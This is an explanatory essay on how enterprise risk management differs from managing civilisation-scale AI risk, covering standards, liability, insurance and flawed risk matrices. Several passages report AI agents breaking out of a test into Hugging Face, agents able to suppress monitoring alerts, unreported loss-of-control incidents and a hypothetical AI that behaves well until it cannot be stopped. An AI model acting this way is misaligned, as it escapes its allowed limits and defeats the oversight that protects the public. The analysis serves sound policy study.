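# Managing civilisation-scale risk from advanced AI, and how it differs from enterprise risk management

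## What is enterprise risk management, and what makes a risk civilisational?

Enterprise risk management is an organisation's coordinated process for identifying, assessing and treating whatever could affect its own objectives. Banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government departments practise it, applying the same methods to data breaches, lawsuits, currency swings and waves of retirements. Civilisational-scale risk is the possibility of harm that kills a large share of humanity or lastingly breaks the institutions it depends on. Pandemics and nuclear war are familiar examples, and many researchers now add frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build those systems have boards, auditors and lawyers who know how to manage ordinary business risk, so it matters how much of that knowledge applies to civilisational risk.

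### One company risk, from start to finish

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the standard general guide, *Risk management* (2018), which practitioners call ISO 31000. ISO offers it as guidance, so a company can follow it but cannot be certified for doing so. Under the guide, a company sets the scope and criteria, identifies the risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, treats them, monitors the result and then repeats the cycle. It consults and keeps records at every step.

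*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works through a very similar cycle with invented figures. One example is a ransomware attack that disables a company's financial systems. Ransomware is software that criminals use to encrypt a victim's files until the victim pays.

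The company begins with scope and criteria. It decides which systems to examine, over what period, and who outside the company has a stake in them. Its senior leaders also state a risk appetite, the amount of risk the company chooses to accept in pursuit of its objectives, and managers turn that into narrower tolerances. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite might be that email works for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance that no interruption in core hours lasts more than five minutes. For the finance systems, leaders might accept an occasional slow afternoon but not a missed payroll.

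A usable risk entry includes a source, a weakness, an asset and a consequence. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse. A more useful entry would say that criminals with a stolen password could enter an undivided network, encrypt the finance servers, and leave the company unable to pay staff or bill customers. It would also include secondary losses, such as contract penalties and departing customers, because omitting them makes the estimate too low.

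Analysts estimate each risk's likelihood and impact. For a cyberattack, the evidence includes past attacks on similar firms, the age of the servers, the state of the backups and the timing, since an outage just before payday costs more than one just after. Some firms rate likelihood and impact in words such as "moderate" and combine the ratings into a score using a grid called a risk matrix. Others plot the chance that a year's losses will exceed a given sum. One such curve in the NIST guide shows a fictional organisation with roughly a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

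For the ransomware attack, Quinn and colleagues put likelihood and impact both at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply them for an exposure of about 80%. (That figure is a score for ranking. It is not the probability of anything.) The company enters it in a risk register, a running list of risks with their scores, responses and owners. These are four entries from the guide's sample register:

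| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Exposure | Response | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware disables financial systems | 0.9 | 0.9 | 80% (high) | Reduce: divide the network, improve backups | $3.7 million |
| Someone loses a portable workstation holding designs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% (moderate) | Reduce: encrypt disks, track devices, back up designs | $275,000 |
| Natural disaster cuts communications | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12% (low) | Transfer: buy business continuity insurance | $125,000 |
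| Thief takes a computer from reception | 0.75 | 0.1 | 7.5% (low) | Accept | $0 |

In the evaluation step, the company compares these scores with its criteria and ranks the risks. Ransomware ranks highest and exceeds what the company will tolerate, so it needs treatment, for which there are four options. The company can avoid a risk by giving up the activity that creates it, which is rarely practical for a finance department. It can reduce the likelihood or the damage. It can transfer part of the loss to another party, usually an insurer, though no insurer can take on the loss of customers' trust. Or it can accept the risk and monitor it.

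The risk that remains after treatment is the residual risk. Suppose the divided network and better backups reduce the likelihood to 0.5 and the impact to 0.3. Exposure falls to 15%, and management decides whether that is within the risk appetite or whether to spend more. Staff then monitor the risk by testing the backups, watching for warning signs and revising the scores as attackers change their methods.

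In enterprise risk management, departments pass their risk registers up to the board, which compares risks such as ransomware, tariffs, product flaws and retiring staff, and divides its money among them. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), a US body whose framework both companies and federal agencies draw on, defines enterprise risk management as the culture, capabilities and practices that organisations build into their strategy to create, preserve and realise value. The 2017 revision of its framework has five components and 20 supporting principles, according to NC State's *COSO Revises Its ERM Framework*. Quinn and colleagues describe the common purpose of enterprise risk management as safeguarding the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation.

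### Effects on objectives, or harm

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. For example, the NIST sample register lists a money-saving move of personnel systems to the cloud alongside thefts and disasters, and gives it a score.

People who write safety standards define risk differently. Their reference is *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, gives the wording of the guide's 1999 edition, which defines risk as a combination of "the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Summaries often narrow this to harm to people, but the 2014 guide also applies to property and the environment.

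The two definitions treat harm to people outside the organisation differently. If an AI model helps someone poison a town's water, the resulting deaths are the harm under the Guide 51 definition, and their probability and severity are the risk. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the deaths count to the extent that they affect the developer's objectives, through lawsuits, a lost licence, or a stated aim of protecting the public. ISO notes that objectives can have different aspects and apply at different levels, so a company can adopt that last objective, but the ISO definition leaves the choice to the company. A government department may have public safety as its whole mission.

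The definition also changes which treatments make sense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its outline from ISO 31000 and much of its content from Guide 51. It leaves transfer and acceptance out of its account of mitigation because neither reduces harm. Insurance compensates the policyholder, but the town's water is still poisoned. Guide 51 instead ranks ways of reducing risk: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. It puts design first because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards break and people ignore instructions.

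### The versions for AI

Three documents adapt enterprise risk management to AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations using it should state why they are building a system, in what setting people will use it, and how it might affect individuals, communities and society. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and a company can be certified against it. Among other things, the company must determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer of AI. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the ISO 31000 process to AI and lists typical sources of risk, such as opacity, a complex environment or a technology not yet ready for its use. Organisations using it should also consider that their controls may fail.

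The AI standards do extend beyond the company, since ISO/IEC 23894 lists "society at large" among the stakeholders. But as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and most of the drafting was done before general-purpose models arrived. A bank can describe the intended use of a credit-scoring model in a paragraph, but the developer of a frontier model can't, because customers adapt the model for uses the developer never considered. When those customers retrain it, it also becomes less clear who is the producer and who is the user. NIST did publish a supplement on generative AI in 2024, which puts more emphasis on misuse, outside testing and monitoring after release.

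### Catastrophic and existential risk

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, loosely defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An event that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would qualify, even if some regions escaped, but one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not.

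Existential risk is a narrower idea. Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a lasting dystopia from which it cannot escape. All three are permanent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, which makes it a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because Europe recovered. Civilisational-scale risk includes both global catastrophic and existential risk.

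AI might lead there in several ways. People could misuse it, for example to make a pathogen or attack power and water systems. AI systems could start acting outside their developers' or anyone else's control, with no easy way to regain it. Human influence over economies and governments could also erode gradually until people can't recover it, without any single disaster marking when that happened.

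### Where the two kinds of risk part

A company that neglects its backups bears much of the resulting damage itself, which is why it will spend $3.7 million to prevent it. When a harm is civilisational, the company can lose no more than everything it owns, and almost all of the loss falls on people who never dealt with it, many of them not yet born.

Enterprise risk management also depends on being able to recover from a failure and learn from it. After a ransomware attack, a company restores its files, at some cost, and improves its defences. This cycle of monitoring and revision could continue after some catastrophes, but not after human extinction.

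The risk management cycle also needs a record of past events. Quinn and colleagues advise companies to study events that have already struck similar organisations, and a company assessing ransomware has plenty to study. There is no comparable record of civilisational losses of control. Databases of AI incidents exist, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary reports and so may favour incidents that attracted publicity over those that were most likely or most severe. Many of the safeguards are also new, so developers cannot state their failure rates as confidently as an engineer can for a pressure valve.

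The last difference is that several organisations can each cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers each run a 1% chance per year of causing one, and each board finds that tolerable. If the chances are independent, the world's risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, every year, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, over a decade. These figures are invented, but real risks from several developers combine in the same way. Avoidance, normally the most complete way to treat a risk, also becomes much less effective, because a developer that shuts down lowers the yearly total only to 3.9% if its rivals carry on.

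The review by Ziosi and colleagues is the most systematic attempt to separate flaws in established risk management from failures to use it. Its 29 authors, led from Oxford, surveyed the literature on five stages of the process (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) and listed the problems that remain open at each. They classified the 39 problems as conflicts with established risk management (close to half), poor implementation of something already agreed (about a third), or a lack of scientific consensus (about a fifth). These shares are only a rough guide, because the review covers AI safety risks of every size and, as its authors warn, a short list of problems at some stage may mean that nobody has yet studied it properly.

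Several of the conflicts bear directly on catastrophe. Developers mostly set their limits by what a model can do, while established practice sets them by the likelihood and severity of harm. Techniques for identifying risks rely on past cases, so they work poorly for events without precedent. Nobody has a good way to add up risks as different as financial loss, mass casualties and violated rights, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Guide 51's preference for safe design is also hard to apply to AI. The nearest equivalent is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, and early evidence suggests that this can remove complex scientific knowledge from a model but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers therefore cannot assume that the measure Guide 51 ranks first will work best.

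The failures of implementation are more familiar, and an experienced auditor from another industry would recognise nearly all of them. They count in favour of conventional risk management, because the method exists and companies apply it badly or not at all. Most companies do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Many outside assessments are less independent than they sound, because the developer chooses the assessor, pays for the work and defines its scope. Monitoring after release is largely voluntary. Companies apply their safety thresholds so differently that outsiders cannot compare them, and they may have few or no rules for using unreleased models internally.

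The 39 problems include the accumulation of risk across companies but not irreversibility. Accumulation comes up in connection with marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. If each developer measures its new model against a rival's latest one, every step can look small while the total climbs. Ziosi and colleagues classify this as poor implementation, and a shared, fixed baseline would help. But the problem seems to go beyond implementation, because ISO 31000 guides each organisation in managing the risks it faces itself. Every developer could follow the standard faultlessly, and nobody would add up the total risk unless a regulator took on the job.

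## Whose losses does a company's risk framework count?

A company using a definition of risk like the one in ISO 31000 usually counts harm to outsiders in its risk register only by the size of the lawsuit or fine it might bring, which may be far smaller than the harm itself. Likewise, leaders usually set risk appetite by how much the company could lose and still carry on. Most risk management techniques were developed to protect one person or company, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025). If a terrorist builds a bioweapon with an AI system, society, not the developer, bears most of the harm. For such risks, the article urges AI developers to learn from environmental risk management, which often deals with harm to outsiders.

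An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Limited liability makes the externality from advanced AI larger, because shareholders can lose only what they invested and victims can collect only what the company owns.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost society $50 trillion. Society's expected loss, meaning the chance multiplied by the damage, is $50 billion a year. The company's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion a year, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Now suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of an accident and cost the company $2 billion a year.

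| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $50 trillion | $500 billion at most |
| Expected loss per year | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly value of halving the chance | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Value minus the safeguard's $2 billion cost | +$23 billion | −$1.75 billion |

Each dollar spent on the safeguard would return $12.50 to society but only 12.5 cents to the company. A risk manager who rejected the safeguard would therefore have followed the enterprise method correctly.

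In general, if an accident would cost society L and the company is worth W, the company gains Δp × min(L, W) from cutting the yearly chance by Δp. Once L is larger than W, it no longer affects the company's gain, which is the same whether the accident would cost $5 trillion or $500 trillion. For the safeguard to pay for itself, the yearly chance would have to be 0.8% rather than 0.1%, or the company would have to be worth $4 trillion.

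This example uses invented numbers and omits considerations on both sides. The company might lose much less than $500 billion, since victims might fail to prove what caused the accident. But the people who run the company would also live through the catastrophe or die in it, and many of them care about that. However, the risk register does not include their motives, and a rival whose leaders care less saves $2 billion a year.

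### Widening the list from inside

One response is to keep the enterprise process and lengthen its list of harms. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, while NIST was still writing its AI framework. They offered NIST ready-made guidance on catastrophic risk and required each piece to fit the enterprise risk management systems that businesses and agencies already run.

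Their list of impacts begins with the company's own operations, reputation and assets. It also covers other organisations, individuals, vulnerable groups and society, including damage to critical infrastructure, national security, democratic institutions and the environment. They tell assessors not to drop a scenario because it seems unlikely, or because nobody can yet measure its probability or consequences. A company can at least enter such a scenario in its risk register and monitor it.

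Barrett and colleagues also adapt a five-level severity scale from NIST's cybersecurity guidance. An event rates "high" if it could have a severe or catastrophic effect on the organisation, on individuals or on society as a whole. They add warning signs for effects on society, such as one model failing in several essential services at the same time, or a system pursuing a badly specified goal. The scale lets an assessor record harm to society, but an event that kills one person can already rate "high", and "very high" requires only several severe effects at once. There is no higher level for an event a million times worse.

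A company might adopt the longer list because, as Barrett and colleagues argue, an event that does great damage to society could also hurt the company's reputation, reduce its sales and expose it to legal liability. This argument is convincing for moderate harms. If a model's bad advice costs its customers $1 billion, the developer can expect lawsuits and cancelled contracts, and it has enough money to cover the resulting losses.

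The argument is weaker when the victims are not customers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and finds that markets discipline companies much better for harm to customers than for harm to outsiders. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.) AI developers work hard to stop their models inventing facts, because unreliable models sell badly. But slightly reducing the chance of a disaster that would harm everyone, whichever company they had bought from, does not make the product better for customers.

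Reputational damage also spreads across an industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public distrusted nuclear power in general. Trout expects an equivalent AI accident to hurt careful developers as well as careless ones, so each developer gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

The losses that rebound on the company also can't exceed what it has. In the $500 billion example, the company's $0.5 billion expected loss already includes every lawsuit and lost customer, so better foresight would not increase it.

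The Berkeley group's later guidance relies less on this argument. In January 2025 the group issued version 1.1 of a fuller document, Barrett, Newman and colleagues' *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The profile says a developer's limits on unacceptable risk should reflect widely recognised ideas of what is unacceptable to users, communities, society and the planet, as well as the organisation's own tolerance. For frontier models, it suggests a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit. It also repeats NIST's advice to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. This is a change from ISO 31000, under which the company chooses its own criteria.

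The profile is still voluntary. It describes itself as "soft law" and gives developers two reasons to follow it. Courts and insurers may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and if following the guidance becomes the norm, developers can be careful without falling behind competitors. The second reason holds only if competitors follow the guidance too. In February 2026 the same Berkeley centre published a companion profile for AI agents, which concedes that competition and the pursuit of profit may lead some companies to invest less in risk management, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The developer in the example would give up $1.75 billion a year by complying, and would need a reason to do so that is not in the register.

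### Making the developer pay

The law could give a company a reason to count society's losses by making the company pay for them. Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people claim compensation from whoever injured them. In the textbook case, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes will keep spending on safety until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. Law professor Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability therefore directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

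Even Weil thinks current US law falls short. The post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two defects: victims must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. To fix the first, Weil proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*. Victims would no longer have to show which extra test a careful developer would have run, which is hard when the industry has no settled standard of care.

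It would not change the figures in the $500 billion example, which assumed the company pays everything it can. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to compensate its victims in full. In the magazine Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Any award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll could be two million.

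Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental hazards in other industries, such as oil and gas drilling, where compulsory insurance has helped. But Trout doubts that it is the main problem with incentives in AI, and uses $20 billion as a test because that is roughly the most insurance any company can buy commercially. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay that much, while several start-ups probably couldn't. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. The race for market share and the founders' overconfidence seem to matter more.

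That is plausible for a $20 billion accident. For a $50 trillion accident, every company is judgment-proof, since the largest are worth only a few trillion dollars. Even a company worth $4 trillion would count only 8% of the loss.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes to address the judgment-proof problem by making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that a court could deal with, and the accident showed that the developer had also risked something far worse, Weil would have the court add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

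In the $500 billion example, no later lawsuit could recover $49.5 billion of society's $50 billion expected annual loss. If the same carelessness also causes one small accident every two years on average, a court would have to add $99 billion to the damages each time to recover that amount. If the safeguard halves the small accidents too, it would then be worth about $25 billion a year to the company, and the company would buy it.

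If small accidents come only once in 50 years, though, each would have to cost the company about $2.5 trillion, five times what it owns, so the judgment-proof problem returns. With these figures, small accidents must be at least 99 times as frequent as the catastrophe for punitive damages to cover the gap.

A developer facing huge penalties for small accidents might prevent those accidents without reducing the larger danger, which would remove everyone's warning signs. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes tying the extra damages closely to how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. A leak of customer data might lead to almost no extra damages, while an agent escaping its test environment might lead to a great deal.

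A court would have to estimate that connection. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that the damages juries set on this basis would give developers an indirect and noisy signal of what to fix. Both objections seem right. A developer would learn what damages it owed years after it had been careless, and the jury would have based the amount on a guess about the probability of something that had never happened.

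California is now suing OpenAI over a near miss, though without using Weil's formula. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

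Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. The nuisance claim matters here because it concerns danger to the public at large, so the case does not depend on finding one victim with very large losses. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, repayment of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. The state would have to prove 200,000 violations by each entity for the penalties alone to reach $1 billion.

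The request most likely to affect safety is for court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. A court order has an advantage over damages because its force does not depend on how much money the company has. It also makes the judge something like a regulator, who decides what safeguards a frontier developer needs.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

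The suit also shows how near-miss liability affects disclosure. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that expects its published findings to be used against it in court has a reason to publish fewer. But withholding them is also risky. Xinhua reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. If the state wins on that point, other developers may decide it is safer to report everything.

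### Insurance

Insurance is the more conventional way to make a company pay in advance. An insurer charges a yearly premium to cover possible accidents, and it charges careful companies less if it can tell how careful they are. This turns a rare future loss into a regular bill that the company can reduce by being safer. The insurer can also inspect the company, refuse cover, require particular precautions or pay for safety research. US car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

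The law would have to make this insurance compulsory, because a judgment-proof company gains little by insuring against losses it would never have to pay. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since a company has less reason to prevent an accident once someone else will pay for it. Insurers have a mixed record of controlling this. Trout's review includes cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers or helped policyholders hide information.

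In the $500 billion example, insurance premiums alone would give the company very little incentive to buy the $2 billion safeguard. At the commercial limit of $20 billion, fair cover against a 0.1% chance costs $20 million a year before the insurer's expenses, and the safeguard would reduce that by $10 million. Even if the cover were added to the company's own assets, as Weil prefers, the money available to victims would rise only from 1% to 1.04% of the loss. The entire surplus of the US property and casualty insurance industry, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion, would pay for little more than 2% of the loss.

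So the case for compulsory insurance rests on smaller accidents and on the insurer's inspectors. The fair premium for a 2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident would be $400 million, enough for a finance director to notice. Trout recommends requiring cover only for catastrophic accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer that the major developers own together. The rules would bar a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would stay within the company. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk in February 2026. Weil also prefers insurers to hired safety auditors, because insurers risk their own capital on their judgement.

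Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US reactor operator buys commercial insurance up to a set amount. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. The Act caps the industry's liability at the insurance plus the pool, and Congress decides what further help to give the victims. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on this model for AI. For a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, Trout would make developers liable without proof of fault, make them the only parties victims could sue, and cap what they owe.

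The shared pool is the most useful part for AI. Because every operator pays for anyone's accident, each has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. The five AI developers in the previous section, each content with its own 1% chance of catastrophe, had no such reason. The cap is harder to justify. It makes the industry insurable, but it also makes the externality legal, since Congress or the victims bear any losses above it. Nuclear power also has dozens of reactors to share the cost and a worst accident of limited size, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of developers and nobody has shown that its worst accident has a limit.

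Commercial insurers have been moving away from covering AI losses. Trout found in 2025 that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover the small losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts or copyright claims. But insurers worry about "silent AI", meaning AI losses that their policies cover only because nobody thought to exclude them. In 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. Policies almost certainly already excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The economy was therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe even before the new exclusions.

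An insurance exclusion has one good effect when the company is solvent, because the company must then bear the loss itself and so has a reason to prevent it. The exclusion also removes an insurer who might have inspected the company's safeguards, although hardly any insurers were in a position to do this for catastrophic accidents.

Insurers say little about severe AI accidents partly because they have no past claims to work from. Terrorism posed a similar difficulty, and the US government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes running the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This looks cheap and worth doing. Insurers could work out, for example, which policies would pay if AI agents disabled a regional power grid, and where the money would run out. Legislators could then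 base the size of an insurance requirement on these estimates rather than on a guess. However, setting a premium also requires an estimate of how likely the scenario is, which the exercise would not provide.

For losses that no private insurer could carry, Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for the risk. This comes closest to correcting the $500 billion example, where the fair premium would be $50 billion a year and the safeguard would reduce it by $25 billion. Unlike punitive damages, the charge would apply before any accident. It would work much like a pollution tax, and the government could spend the proceeds on safety. But officials would have to estimate the yearly chance of the loss, and the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% would change the bill by $45 billion, giving developers a strong incentive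 to argue for the lower figure.

### When nobody is left to pay

Liability and ordinary insurance encourage a developer to take care because it expects a claim after an accident. After human extinction there would be no claimant, court or insurer. A permanent collapse might leave survivors, but probably no institutions able to collect a debt. A government guarantee doesn't solve this problem. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risk.

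Premiums and damages for near misses avoid part of this difficulty, because the developer pays while there is still someone to pay. But an insurer could not use claims to correct its price for extinction risk, as a car insurer does when it misjudges the risk of accidents. An insurer that underpriced extinction would collect premiums and report profits every year until extinction happened, and its accounts would never show the mistake.

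The reply is that liability and insurance might still reduce existential risk if they help prevent the smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe. Trout says existential risks are obviously commercially uninsurable, but expects measures against lesser catastrophes to reduce them to the extent that the two are correlated. Some of these risks probably are correlated. A model that gives amateurs real help with pathogens may well contribute to a small outbreak before a large one. OpenAI's agents did limited damage when they escaped from a test, and fixing whatever let them out may also prevent something worse.

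Other dangers might give no warning. If an AI system behaved well until nobody could stop it, there would be no smaller accidents beforehand for courts to punish or insurers to price. Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only when they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and he is not sure that any politically viable policy would do much about large incidents that are not.

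## Do standard risk tools work for rare and extreme outcomes?

A company that decided to count society's losses in full would still have to measure them. Its risk department would probably start with the tools it already uses for fraud, outages and stolen laptops. Those tools work best when losses are fairly frequent and not much larger than past ones.

### Risk matrices

Many companies number the categories on a risk matrix and multiply a risk's two numbers to get its score. A five-by-five matrix might use these categories:

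| Number | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $50,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | $500,000 to $5 million |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | $5 million to $50 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $50 million |

A risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity scores a 50% chance of losing $10 million as 4 × 4 = 16, and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion as 1 × 5 = 5. The expected losses are $5 million and $10 billion, so the risk that is 2,000 times larger gets less than a third of the score. The top severity category has no upper limit, so $10 trillion counts the same as $60 million. Similarly, one chance in 200 and one in a billion both fall in the bottom likelihood category.

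Risk matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, a problem Cox calls range compression in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. Two assessors can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because categorising an uncertain consequence requires judgement.

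Cox's most damaging result is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when the more severe hazards are less frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains this with a two-by-two matrix whose scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5. Suppose all the hazards lie on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with frequency 0.375 and severity 0.375 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. A hazard with frequency 0.65 and severity 0.1 rates medium because it is frequent. But multiplying frequency by severity gives about 0.14 for the "low" hazard and 0.065 for the "medium" one. By this measure, every medium hazard on the line is a smaller risk than every low one.

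This pattern is common in practice because organisations have already worked to make their worst hazards rare. Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much it matters using 12 infections that people could catch from donated blood in Canada. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Yet the matrix never put a real infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk. The researchers produced such a reversal only by adding hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. Their matrix probably did fairly well because each step on its scales was a factor of ten, which is not true of many company matrices.

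The way categories are numbered can also reverse a ranking. A study of 30 papers that recommended matrices, published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found that some users give the worst category the highest number and others give it the lowest. Under the numbering above, a risk that rates 3 on both scales outranks the $10 trillion catastrophe by 9 to 5. If 1 is the worst category, the scores are the same but the lower one is more urgent, so the catastrophe ranks first. The researchers also looked for published evidence that matrices improve risk decisions and found none.

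Some of these problems come from bad design, but one limit applies even to well-designed matrices. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for a matrix's colours to agree with the underlying numbers. One condition is that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. In the matrix above, the cell with the lowest likelihood and highest severity includes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $60 million, an expected loss of $60. The cell that is lowest on both scales includes a 0.9% chance of losing $40,000, an expected loss of $360. If the second cell is green, the first cannot be red without breaking Cox's condition. Nearly every civilisational risk that a company thinks unlikely belongs in that first cell.

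Companies and regulators still use matrices for frontier AI. Some developers include basic ones in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts an entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as a risk estimate, as Ziosi and colleagues note. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend matrices to AI developers because they help people compare risks and set priorities, but warn that none of the techniques they review, alone or together, is enough to assess catastrophic risk.

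Defenders of risk matrices can fix the arithmetic by making each step on both scales a factor of ten and having assessors add the numbers. Every extra point then means roughly ten times the expected loss, so the $10 million risk scores about 7 and the $10 trillion risk scores 10. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a redesigned matrix with scales that expand in a similar way, which the UK used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Even with this better version, people answered only 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. A company can also require that any risk in the top severity category go to the board, whatever its score.

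*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ordinal categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions. That is good advice for ransomware, but for an AI catastrophe, someone would have to estimate a distribution for an event that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision.

### Value at risk

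Banks use a more mathematical tool called value at risk, the loss a firm expects not to exceed over a given period at a given level of confidence. If a company's yearly value at risk is $100 million at 99.9% confidence, it expects to lose more than $100 million in at most one year in 1,000.

The measure ignores how far losses might exceed the 99.9% figure. Suppose a company sometimes loses $100 million in a year and has a 1-in-2,000 annual chance of a far larger loss. The larger loss is too rare to affect the figure, whatever its size. Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst 0.1% of years. In this example, the company suffers the larger loss in half of those years and loses $100 million in the other half.

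| Size of the 1-in-2,000 loss | Value at risk, 99.9% | Expected shortfall, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $550 million |
| $500 billion | $100 million | About $250 billion |
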